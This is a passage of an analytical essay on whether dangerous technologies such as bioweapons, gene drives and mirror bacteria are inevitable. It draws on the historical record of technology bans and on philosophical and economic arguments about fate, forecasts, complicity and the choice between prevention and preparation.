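The biological weapons treaty bears most directly on the inevitability thesis, because some of these weapons spread by themselves. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and possession of such weapons. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, but then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military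 plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) writes that Soviet bioweapons research was the best example he could think of where a government secretly did what most people consider unethical.

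Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the number of deaths at Sverdlovsk was limited by how much escaped and where the wind carried it. Former officials have said that the programme also worked on smallpox, which does spread between people. If the plant had leaked smallpox instead, the amount released would have mattered far less.

The biological weapons treaty failed for about two decades to stop one of its main parties from making the weapons, yet no state is known to have attacked a population with a contagious disease since 1972. States have reason to hold back even without the treaty, because a contagious weapon can infect the attacker's own people. Sandberg credits a strong taboo and broad political agreement with limiting the spread of biological weapons for now, but thinks the risk may be growing. He contrasts them with chemical weapons, which some states and a few individuals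 have acquired or used, although the chemical weapons treaty has a fairly effective enforcement organisation. A nerve gas does harm roughly in proportion to the amount released, whereas the harm from biological weapons could reach its maximum with a smaller release, yet their treaty has no inspectors.

The ban on blinding lasers is a clearer success. The United Nations issued the protocol in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said this was the first time states had prohibited a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle since they banned exploding bullets in 1868. Sandberg adds that interest in blinding lasers appears to be low, and that armed forces have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may get around part of the ban. Governments also have many other ways to disable enemy soldiers.

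People disagree about why nobody clones human beings. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning, and there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned child. Sandberg thinks the restriction worked simply because very few people wanted the technology. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks human cloning and genetic modification both have substantial economic value. She argues that countries could become more competitive by genetically altering their populations, but that they barely pursue the idea, even without an agreement between them.

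Her argument is stronger for genetic modification than for cloning, because parents might pay for healthier children, while it is hard to see what a country would gain from copying existing people. A few people have already gone ahead with modification. In China, the scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos that became babies, and the authorities imprisoned him. For most purposes, a handful of births still counts as successful restraint, because each case is separate and the harm doesn't multiply. If the first edited embryo had been enough to do the worst harm, restraint would have failed completely with He's work.

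Encryption software had none of these advantages. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption because it worried about crime and national security. Export controls work on things that customs officers can stop, but anyone could copy the code and send it over the internet. Many businesses also needed encryption for online trade, which was growing. Sandberg concludes that these two factors largely defeated the controls.

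Prohibiting recreational drugs has taken more effort than perhaps any other kind of criminal law, and many people still use them. Sandberg says prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while criminals developed new ways of making fentanyl and new substances that the law didn't yet cover. He concludes that bans in general affect scientists and businesses more than people who already break the law, because scientists usually work openly and depend on employers and funders, and businesses fear lawsuits.

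A ban that restrains mainly law-abiding people works poorly for drugs, because it stops much of the useful work and leaves much of the trade. It could work well for a technology that only well-funded scientists can develop, as is true of mirror bacteria for now, because nobody else would be able to develop it.

### What the surveys counted

Writers can pick single cases to suit a conclusion, so several have tried to collect cases more widely. The technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology over the last thousand years. He counted official injunctions against a specific technology by a culture, religious group or nation, but not those by individuals or small localities. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he reports finding about 40 and concludes that bans are rare, hard to enforce and short-lived. He writes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements"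 and that a technology banned in one place thrives in another and eventually returns.

He also plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, and found that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. But the chart includes only bans that have ended, so it would show bans getting shorter even if their lengths had not changed. Suppose half of all bans have always lasted 10 years and half 200. In a chart drawn in 2000, bans that began before 1800 would last 105 years on average. Those that began in the twentieth century would appear to last only 10, because none of the long ones would have ended.

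The evidence for some of the longest bans is also uncertain. Kelly says that Japan outlawed guns for a century, whereas Maas gives 250 years. Kelly also says that Ming China banned ships of exploration for three centuries, but Sandberg calls the content, length and effect of the Chinese sea bans highly debatable, and notes that they were aimed at piracy and rebellion. He finds even less evidence for the Ottoman ban on printing, which people often cite as a success. Better-documented cases include Canada's ban on margarine, which lasted from 1886 to 1949 and owed much to lobbying by dairy farmers. Its end is little evidence of whether people would abandon a ban on something deadly.

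Maas found far more cases than Kelly because he looked for restraint of any kind, including delays and projects that governments dropped, while Kelly counted only formal injunctions. In online comments on his project, Maas described a list of about 160 candidate cases, with his own subjective rating of how strong the restraint was, and said many still needed further investigation. His examples include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and Teller's unbuilt design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

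The reasons technologies were held back vary so much that we learn little from counting cases. The Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network, nuclear-powered aircraft were too risky and expensive, and treaties ended American weather control programmes that had begun during the Vietnam War. For centuries English investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but weak batteries explain the change at least as well.

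The research group AI Impacts set a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but chose not to pursue it because of the harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching published work, then answer a standard set of questions about each. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are on a separate list of plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

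The first case is reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Korzekwa estimates that this could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for perhaps a thousandth of that amount, but scientists and campaigners have effectively stopped even small experiments. The second is nuclear power. Many countries restrict it, and the resulting losses sometimes reach tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. The third is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. This might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but ethics boards and medical norms prevented it until several vaccines had already passed ordinary trials.

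Korzekwa thinks social norms account for much of the restraint, especially where regulation backed them up. A company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would be fined and would also lose its standing in medicine. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Nuclear plants became cheaper to build with experience until about 1970, when opposition and regulation began to slow construction. Builders then gained less experience, so the plants stayed expensive.

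These norms can also be fragile. Climate scientists largely avoided research on cooling the planet until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold. Norms also tend to be local, as Korzekwa notes. France, for example, builds nuclear plants more readily than Italy. Scientific communities cross borders, though, so their disapproval applies in more places than most national laws do.

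Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. Most of the gain from a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, so no company or government could have collected much of it. He also observes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount built. Someone who worries about nuclear waste, for example, probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one. Restricting nuclear power in some countries was therefore worthwhile to people who feared it, even though other countries kept building plants. The three cases show that people forgo valuable technologies, but none of them required every country to give up a technology completely and permanently.

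### Bans that leak

Sandberg concluded from his examples that a ban is more likely to work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, if few people want it, and if one authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

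The single point of enforcement can lie outside the technology itself. A 2006 American law left online gambling legal but stopped banks and credit card companies from processing the payments. Some people got around it, but Sandberg thinks it prevented a large market from growing. By contrast, when the federal government cut off its funding for most embryonic stem cell research, private donors and states paid for the work instead.

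Sandberg also concluded that "None of the bans have been watertight." In a 2002 passage quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Bostrom wrote that a complete ban would be extremely difficult, at least for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. He thought imperfect regulation might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with destructive machines that copied themselves in nature, "even a single breach could be terminal".

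Nielsen found this too dismissive of bans. The locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar, he wrote, but they are still worth having. He also questioned whether a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, may have made some kinds of reactor too expensive for anyone to develop, even though no law banned them. Grace sees a related habit among people who worry about AI. She thinks they treat a rule as worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project, though she adds that this description may be unfair to them.

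Bostrom's distinction still holds after these replies, but it doesn't make imperfect bans useless. A ban that stops most groups makes a first success less likely, as closing some of the virus laboratories would, even though that success would be just as terrible if it happened.

### Missing cases and easy successes

Lists of past technologies tend to leave out those that nobody built, because they leave few records. Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, while abandoned proposals get little attention. Historians may also conclude that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. Both errors make restraint look rarer than it was. Grace goes further and says that the world "barely pursues any technologies", since inventors could make countless machines that nobody wants.

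Kelly concludes the opposite, that adoption is the default, mainly because he starts from technologies that somebody had already developed and other people wanted to use. The relevant technologies for the inevitability thesis are those that somebody would have a serious reason to develop, whether or not anybody did, so neither starting point is quite right.

Bans on unwanted technologies look like successes, which can make bans in general seem more effective than they are. In 1977 states agreed to ban the military use of techniques that cause severe or lasting changes to the environment. Nobody uses weather as a weapon today, but Sandberg notes that the method tried in Vietnam was limited and unreliable, and that useful weather weapons still don't exist. Kelly's method can make bans seem less effective than they are, because governments seldom forbid what nobody wants. A list of formal prohibitions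 therefore contains many things that people wanted badly and would work hard to get back.

Demand alone doesn't make a technology arrive quickly, however. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay suggests that economic pressure is weaker than people often assume. Penicillin was still developed eventually, as Kelly would have predicted.

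Secret violations can make a ban look successful for years. In 1978, a year before the Sverdlovsk leak, a historian would probably have listed the biological weapons treaty as a success. Some current violations may be equally unknown. No historian would survive to record a technology that killed everyone, so even a perfect record of avoiding such technologies is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

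### What stayed near zero

Most of these technologies don't have early saturation. One edited baby, one encrypted message or one nuclear plant does a small part of the harm that opponents fear. The best candidates for early saturation are contagious biological weapons, as well as gene drives and mirror bacteria if they are as dangerous as some scientists think. Genetic engineering was also a candidate in the 1970s, when some researchers feared that bacteria with recombined DNA might spread disease. As Grace notes, they organised a moratorium on some of the work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Research then continued and no such epidemic occurred, but this may show only that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

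People have so far kept the worst version of each of these technologies near zero. The few people capable of starting one mostly worked in laboratories that depended on governments, funders or colleagues. Hardly anyone stood to gain much from the worst version, and those who started it could expect to suffer from it too. For genetic engineering and mirror bacteria, scientists also warned of the dangers before an industry had formed around the work.

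Visibility seems to have mattered less than Sandberg's conditions suggest, since a biological weapons laboratory is fairly easy to hide. Low demand and scarce expertise did more to limit these weapons. The Soviet Union had both the demand and the expertise, and it broke the rule against possession within a few years. The world's safety then depended on accidents staying small and on the Soviet government's decision not to use the weapons. None of the surveys describes a case where many people wanted and could easily start a process whose worst harm comes from a small amount, yet nobody started it.

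The record is also short. If the chance of a catastrophic release of a contagious weapon is the same every year, the half century since the treaty makes a chance above about 6% a year unlikely, because fifty years would then pass without a release less than one time in twenty. But if the chance were 2% a year, fifty years would still pass without a release more than a third of the time, and the chance of a release in the next fifty would be about 64%.

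## Whether "it will happen" implies "nothing can be done"

Suppose the forecast in step 4 is right, and there is a 90% chance that an escaped virus will cause a pandemic this century. Step 5 also assumes that effort would hardly change that probability. The value of an effort is the difference between the probability of a pandemic with it and without it, and a forecast gives only one probability. A drug may lower one patient's chance of dying from 90% to 60%, while another patient with a 5% chance may have no treatment that helps.

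The forecast also includes a guess about what people will do. If the forecaster expects governments to inspect laboratories half-heartedly, then 90% is the chance of a pandemic under half-hearted inspection. The chance under thorough inspection could be 80% or 20%.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers called one general argument against making any effort the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing at all. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC, translated 1942), gave the example of someone who is ill. The argument goes that you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero noted that the argument works just as well without fate, if it starts from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

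By the same reasoning, money spent on preventing a pandemic is wasted if the pandemic is coming and unnecessary if it isn't. To see why this reasoning is tempting, suppose recovery is worth 100 to the patient and the doctor charges 1.

| | Patient recovers | Patient doesn't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a doctor | 99 | −1 |
| Doesn't call | 100 | 0 |

In both columns the patient is better off by 1 without the doctor. But comparing column by column is valid only if calling the doctor doesn't affect which column the patient ends up in. If calling the doctor raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 90%, the expected value is 89 with the doctor and 50 without.

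Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he needed an answer to the argument that nothing can be done. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because wrestling takes two people. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. Likewise, calling the doctor may be as fated as recovering. Cicero's translator calls such events "condestinate", or fated together.

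Chrysippus's example of a simple fact was the day of Socrates' death, which he took to be settled whatever Socrates did. This is a poor example because, by Plato's account, Socrates refused a friend's offer to help him escape from prison before his execution, so the date depended a good deal on what he did.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought this line of argument careless. He argued that if earlier causes bring everything about, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Scholars still disagree about whether the Stoics can answer the idle argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of it as a real problem for them.

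The inevitability thesis doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because its forecast comes from counting laboratories and years. Chrysippus's reply holds even if everything is fated, so it certainly holds if things are merely likely. A pandemic that starts in a laboratory is a complex fact in his sense, because somebody has to keep the virus and somebody has to make a mistake with it. "The virus will escape whatever anyone does" is therefore wrong in the same way as "Milo will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent".

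A defender can weaken the claim from "whatever anyone does" to "whatever you do". The government of a small country with no such laboratories can't close the ones abroad, so an escape from them is about as far outside its control as an earthquake. For that government the practical claim may be nearly true, and it should prepare for an escape by buying masks. But the governments that own the laboratories can't use this defence as a group, since together they control whether anyone keeps the virus.

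### Robust events

In *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem explains inevitability without appealing to fate. She treats necessity as a matter of degree, so that an event is more necessary the less sensitive it is to earlier conditions. An event was close to necessary if many different pasts would all have led to it, and contingent if a small change would have prevented it.

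Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, uses this account to separate determinism from inevitability, which people often confuse. In a deterministic world, each state of the world allows only one later state. But two deterministic histories that start out almost identical may drift far apart or come together again. So one can believe that the First World War was fully determined and also that it might not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the 1914 attack. Calling the war inevitable adds the claim that it would have happened even if he had lived.

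Bakaiev, in a master's thesis on alternative histories, recounts that six assassins were waiting for the archduke that day, and that Gavrilo Princip killed him only after two others had failed. The assassination could therefore succeed even if any one man failed, but it depended heavily on the archduke coming to Sarajevo. Bakaiev concludes that an event with several potential causes is hard to prevent but need not be inevitable.

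So anyone who calls an event robust has to say which changes would not have prevented it. Supporters of the technological imperative cite simultaneous invention, which suggests that many inventions would have been made even without any given inventor. It is much weaker evidence that they would have been made if all the inventors had agreed not to make them. For step 5, the relevant changes are the policies governments could adopt, and some of these are much larger than the accidents historians usually imagine.

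Robustness also depends on how one describes the event. In a later paper, *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning*, Ben-Menahem holds that claims about what would have happened are sensitive to the description they use but are still objective. "A war between European powers in the early twentieth century" may have been hard to avoid, but "a war that began in the summer of 1914 after a murder in Sarajevo" was much easier to avoid.

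It can also be nearly certain that some version of a technology will arrive one day, while its date, maker and form remain open. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one of ten laboratories will make mirror bacteria in the next seventy years, and that each laboratory is equally likely to be first and each decade equally likely to be when it happens. The chance that a particular laboratory makes them first in a particular decade is then only about 1.3%.

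These details often matter more than whether the process happens at all. Releasing a gene drive that dies out below a threshold is very different from releasing one that spreads from a few animals, though "somebody released a gene drive" describes both. The date matters if a defence may arrive first, as with the vaccine that might be ready before the virus escapes. Early saturation makes some of these details less important. If every version of a process does the worst harm at its first escape, choosing between versions gains little, and the date is most of what can still be influenced.

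An event can also become more robust over time. According to Bouterse, believers in contingency think that the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because by then scientists had passed up many alternative directions. If so, "nothing can be done" may be false about a technology today but true in thirty years. Mirror bacteria may be at the early stage now, when few groups could make them and nobody has invested much in them.

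### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasters often treat everyone's conduct as fixed, including their own. Suppose a minister predicts that an agreement to keep the virus out of laboratories will collapse, and therefore refuses to pay for inspectors. The agreement then collapses for lack of inspectors. The prediction was correct, but only because the minister ignored how the ministry's own decision could affect the outcome and then acted on the prediction.

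The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. The rumour comes true only if many depositors believe it, since one worried depositor does the bank no harm.

The number of believers can matter in the same way for the virus. Suppose ten governments each inspect their laboratories as long as they think a pandemic is avoidable. If all ten inspect, the chance of a pandemic is 10%, and each government that stops adds 8 percentage points. A forecaster announces a chance of 90%. If one government believes this and stops inspecting, the chance rises to 18% and the forecast is still far too high. If all ten believe it, the chance rises to 90% and the forecast is right. But a forecast of 10% would also have been right if all ten had believed it, so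 we can't use a good record of accuracy to decide which of the two to publish.

Beliefs about other people's beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose two laboratories are each deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Other holds back | Other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
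| Goes ahead | 8 | 3 |

Each laboratory's best outcome, worth 10, is that both hold back, and its worst, worth 0, is that it alone holds back. Going ahead is worth 8 if the other holds back and 3 if both go ahead. If a laboratory thinks the other will hold back with probability r, the expected value is 10r for holding back and 3 + 5r for going ahead, so holding back is better when r is above 60%. If both put r at 70%, both hold back. If a respected expert then persuades them that the technology is inevitable, and r falls to 50%, both go ahead and each ends up with 3 instead of 10.

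Now suppose that going ahead alone is worth 12 instead of 8. Going ahead is then better whatever the other laboratory does, so no forecast can change the result. The expert who calls the race unavoidable here is only describing it. To stop the race, somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example with inspections and fines.

Other forecasts have no effect because their subject can't respond, as with an earthquake, or because hardly anyone hears them. Some prevent what they predict, as a warning that a dam will burst can do by leading engineers to repair it. Whether a warning has this effect depends partly on its wording. Kennedy's forecast of fifteen or twenty nuclear powers came with the condition "unless we are successful", which gave listeners a reason to act that the phrase "whatever one does" would have removed.

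Forecasts of inevitability are more dangerous than a rumour about a bank, because one believer may be enough to make them come true. A bank fails only if many depositors panic, but one laboratory may be able to start a pandemic by itself. The believer might be a scientist who would otherwise have refused the project but now thinks it is bound to happen anyway.

Some people also work to bring about what they say is certain. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* gives the examples of Ohio State and Purdue, two American universities that have required students to use AI or be competent with it. The newsletter describes it as curious that people convinced AI is inevitable spend so much money and power on making sure of it. In some cases, the explanation may be that a company thinks some kind of AI is coming regardless and spends its money to make sure people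 use its own.

### History as an alibi

People who help to bring about an event may be responsible for it even when no one person can prevent it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin worried that talk of inevitability hides this. He published his lecture *Historical Inevitability* in 1954 but had delivered it under the title "History as an Alibi", according to a bibliography from Wolfson College, Oxford.

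Berlin argued that if laws of history determine what people do, they can't choose to do otherwise, and praise and blame make no sense. Since people can't seriously give up praising and blaming, he thought they should be suspicious of such laws. He also accused believers in inevitability of using it as a "moral alibi" to shift responsibility onto "vast impersonal forces". The Marxist historian Isaac Deutscher (1955) conceded this accusation in his review, even though much of Berlin's lecture attacked Marxism. Deutscher also admired a remark Berlin had quoted from the American judge Louis Brandeis, that "the irresistible is often only that which is not resisted".

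Henry Fairlie was less generous. In The Spectator (1955), he welcomed Berlin's attack on those who call events irresistible, but asked where Berlin's moral judgements were supposed to come from. He thought that nobody can call an action good or bad without some idea of what human action is for, and Berlin had rejected every view that gives the world a purpose. This requirement seems too demanding, because people who disagree completely about the purpose of life can agree that it is wrong to be careless with a deadly virus.

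The historian E. H. Carr gave a better reply in *What Is History?* (1961). He denied that explaining an action excuses it. In his view, all human actions are both free and determined, depending on how one looks at them. In everyday life, people look for the causes of what others do and still hold them responsible. For example, a court can accept that a driver crashed because he was drunk, and convict him for the same reason.

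Carr's reply weakens Berlin's argument against determinism but strengthens the complaint about alibis. If people can be blamed for determined actions, they can also be blamed for actions that contribute to a robust event. Princip is guilty of murdering the archduke whether or not the other assassins along the route would have killed him otherwise.

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a complaint like Berlin's about his own field. In a passage that The Convivial Society quotes, he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". The "forces" that the inevitability thesis relies on are mostly other people, such as rival scientists, ministers and investors, each of whom can blame the others.

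### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that another scientist would take it otherwise.

Glover's most famous example concerns a related excuse, that one's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred villagers are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's bowl. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go hungry again, though no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover thought the second raid was as bad as the first, and concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole.

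The bean example doesn't settle the scientist's case, however. A bandit who stays at home saves a hundred beans, but if the scientist refuses the job, someone else may do the same work.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither killer made a difference to whether the victim died, so if only the separate effect of each act counted, neither would have done wrong. Parfit thought this absurd, and held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he included only the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

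If any one of the three AI developers stopped alone, it would lower the risk of catastrophe by only 2.9 percentage points, but together they could remove the whole risk. On Parfit's view, each of them may therefore be acting wrongly, and the small effect of stopping alone does not excuse them.

The scientist's case is slightly different. Bakaiev quotes the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between overdetermination, where several causes have an equal claim to have produced the effect, and preemption, where one cause produces it while another is in reserve. Parfit's two killers are a case of overdetermination. "Someone else will" describes preemption, as when one sniper fires while a second stands ready. The first sniper is clearly the killer, though the second sniper's readiness may show that the victim was doomed.

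That is a strong point about blame, but a defender of the excuse can reply that blame is irrelevant, and that if the victim dies either way, no one should have to give up a salary just to avoid taking part. The best case for the excuse comes from a 1973 example by Bernard Williams. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. If only results matter, George should accept the job and do it slowly. But Williams used the case to argue that results aren't all that matters, because people's actions should express their own commitments.

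Whether George's argument works depends on the chance s that someone takes his place and the harm k that person would do, as a multiple of the harm George would do. If George's own harm is 1, the expected harm after he refuses is sk, so refusing prevents 1 − sk. The excuse succeeds only if sk is at least 1. With s = 0.9 and k = 1.2, sk is 1.08, so accepting leads to slightly less expected harm than refusing. With s = 0.9 and k = 1, refusing prevents a tenth of the harm, which would be eight million expected deaths if the harm is a pandemic that kills eighty million people.

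Early saturation therefore makes the excuse harder to use. If almost any release does the worst harm, a more zealous replacement can't make the result much worse, so k stays close to 1. The excuse then works only if s is almost exactly 1. It is stronger if George is unusually careful, since a careless replacement would be more likely to cause a release. A laboratory with an excellent safety record might truthfully say that if it gave up the work, a less careful one would take over.

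People who use the excuse rarely estimate either number. They also tend to assume that their refusal would affect nobody else, although a scientist who resigns publicly can make the post harder to fill, and if the likely candidates agreed to refuse, s would fall for all of them.

Weizenbaum rejected the whole calculation. He described a university official who defended an unpopular decision by saying, "We could have taken a moral stand, but what good would that have done?" Weizenbaum answered that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. This can be a reason for George to refuse even when sk is above 1, though it gives no reason to think his refusal will protect anyone.

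### When some harm is unavoidable

People who come to believe that some harm is unavoidable may become more willing to do more of it. *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable* (Berman and Kupor, 2020) investigated this in six studies with a total of 2,152 online participants.

In the opening study, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two choices. One group could feed 100 families without touching the rainforest, or feed 500 by destroying one acre. The other group could destroy one acre, or destroy two and again feed 400 more families. In the first group, 46.1% chose to destroy the additional acre, compared with 78.4% in the second.

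The next four studies made the same comparison for other harms. In the table, φ measures the strength of the effect, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect association).

| Extra harm and benefit | Accepted when harm was avoidable | Accepted when some harm was unavoidable | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One acre of rainforest for food for 400 families | 46.1% | 78.4% | 0.33 |
| Ending life support for one dying child for about $50,000 to $60,000 of cancer research | 28.6% | 69.9% | 0.41 |
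| $1 to the opposing political party for $2 to one's own | 35.1% | 67.5% | 0.32 |
| A half-inch hole in the ozone layer for food for 3 million children | 21.6% | 61.5% | 0.41 |
| Pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley to save three | 25.5% | 59.3% | 0.34 |

The political study used real donations, which the researchers made on behalf of participants who won a raffle. In the life-support study, the extra death brought in less money in the group that accepted it more often ($49,200, compared with $60,000 in the other group).

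In the trolley study's third group, pushing a second person saved only two more lives. Acceptance was 38.6%, still above the 25.5% among people who could avoid pushing anyone, though the effect was much smaller (φ = 0.14). So the second harmful act's better ratio of benefit to harm isn't the only reason people accept more harm.

In the last study, each participant faced both kinds of choice, this time about clearing rainforest for water-treatment plants. Before choosing, 76.2% had said that cutting down rainforest was unacceptable however great the benefits. Among these people, acceptance of one more cleared acre rose from 42.0% when they could avoid clearing any to 67.1% when they couldn't. Among the others, it rose from 68.4% to 74.0%, which was not statistically significant. Berman and Kupor suggest that when people have to break a principle, they want breaking it to be worth it.

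The trolley study suggests that calling a pandemic inevitable does not make people careless about causing one. In every group, at least one person was going to die whatever the participants chose, yet those who could avoid pushing anyone were still reluctant to push. People were more willing to push when they had to commit some harmful act themselves, but knowing that someone would be harmed anyway was not enough.

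The findings therefore apply best to someone who already feels compelled to take part. For example, a government that thinks it has to keep one dangerous laboratory may find it easier to approve a second. The studies didn't test the position of someone who only believes that foreigners will cause a pandemic. Most of the choices were also imaginary, and online survey participants have less to lose than a minister or a scientist.

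Accepting more harm isn't always a mistake. When harm levels off early, the second acre or the second laboratory may do less damage than the first, so someone who can't avoid the first has good reason to reconsider the benefits of the second. In the experiments, though, the extra harm was described in the same terms whether or not other harm had come before it.

### False hope

A defender of the inevitability thesis can accept that something can be done and still keep much of the thesis's practical advice. Money, skilled people and political attention are limited. If prevention is very unlikely to succeed, relying on it diverts these resources from preparation, meaning spending that lowers the loss if the harm occurs. A town that trusts its sea wall may never plan an evacuation. Officials negotiating a ban may not want to publish plans for its failure, because that would suggest they expect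 it to fail.

False hope can also last a long time, because successful prevention and good luck look the same. Supporters of a weak treaty on biological weapons, for example, could credit it for decades without an attack that were really due to luck. Those who expect the worst can hold their view just as long, because they can always say "not yet". But if they are wrong, they have only bought vaccines that nobody needed, whereas misplaced hope leaves people without vaccines when an attack comes.

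This is the best argument for step 5, and it has a medical parallel. Doctors sometimes continue a harsh treatment because neither they nor the family can bear to stop. An honest prognosis would serve the patient better, because she could spend her last months at home instead of in hospital.

The argument is weaker where despair can raise the danger, as it did when the ten governments stopped inspecting. The forecast then partly causes what it predicts, so accepting it is more than facing an unwelcome truth. The argument is also weaker where preparation can do little, as with mirror bacteria, because money taken from prevention would have few good uses.

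Above all, the argument needs evidence that further prevention would achieve little, and a high probability of disaster isn't evidence of that. A doctor who advises a patient to stop chemotherapy should be able to cite trials in which the drug didn't help similar patients, not just the fact that most people with the disease die of it.

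## Choosing between preventing a harm and preparing for it

A government dividing a budget between preventing a pandemic and preparing for one needs to know what each would achieve. If p is the chance that the pandemic happens within some period and D is the loss if it does, the expected loss is pD. The government can reduce this by lowering p through prevention or D through preparation.

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, call prevention, which lowers p, "self-protection" and preparation, which lowers D, "self-insurance". In health, diet and exercise make an illness less likely, while early detection makes it less severe (Ehrlich and Yin 2012, *The Problem of the Uninsured*). Some economists, including Courbage, Peter and colleagues in *Prevention and Precaution*, use "prevention" for both.

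### Comparing proportional cuts

Suppose the next unit of money could lower either p by a small amount Δp or D by a small amount ΔD. Prevention would save Δp × D, and preparation would save p × ΔD. Prevention is the better use of the money if

Δp × D > p × ΔD.

Dividing both sides by pD gives

Δp / p > ΔD / D.

So the money should go to prevention if it would cut p by a larger proportion than preparation would cut D.

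Suppose a pandemic has probability p = 0.9 and would do damage D = 100, so the expected loss is 90. Lowering p by 0.1 reduces the expected loss by 10, to 80. Lowering D by 5% reduces it by 4.5, to 85.5. Prevention is better here, even though the pandemic is very likely either way, because it cuts p by about 11% and preparation cuts D by only 5%. Preparation would be better if the same money could buy enough vaccine to lower D by 20%, which would reduce the expected loss by 18. Even with the 5% cut in D, preparation would be better if inspections lowered p by only 0.02, which would reduce the expected loss by 2.

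The next table repeats the comparison for pandemics that are less likely.

| Chance p | Saved by lowering p by 0.1 | Saved by lowering D by 5% | Saved by lowering D by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

A high probability strengthens the case for preparation, because the vaccine is more likely to be needed. But it doesn't make a given reduction in p any less valuable, since lowering p by 0.1 saves 10 in every row. Prevention can still be a poor choice at a high p if the reduction becomes hard to achieve, for example when so many laboratories could start the pandemic that closing a few hardly changes the total chance. Someone has to estimate that difficulty separately, because the 90% forecast doesn't include it.

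The best plan usually includes both prevention and preparation, because the cheapest and most effective measures of each kind come first and later ones achieve less. Suppose successive units of prevention would cut the remaining p by 12%, 8% and 4%, and successive units of preparation would cut the remaining D by 10%, 5% and 2%. A government with three units to spend should buy two of prevention and one of preparation, for cuts of 12%, 8% and 10%. The expected loss then falls from 90 to about 66, compared with about 75 if the government spends all three units on preparation.

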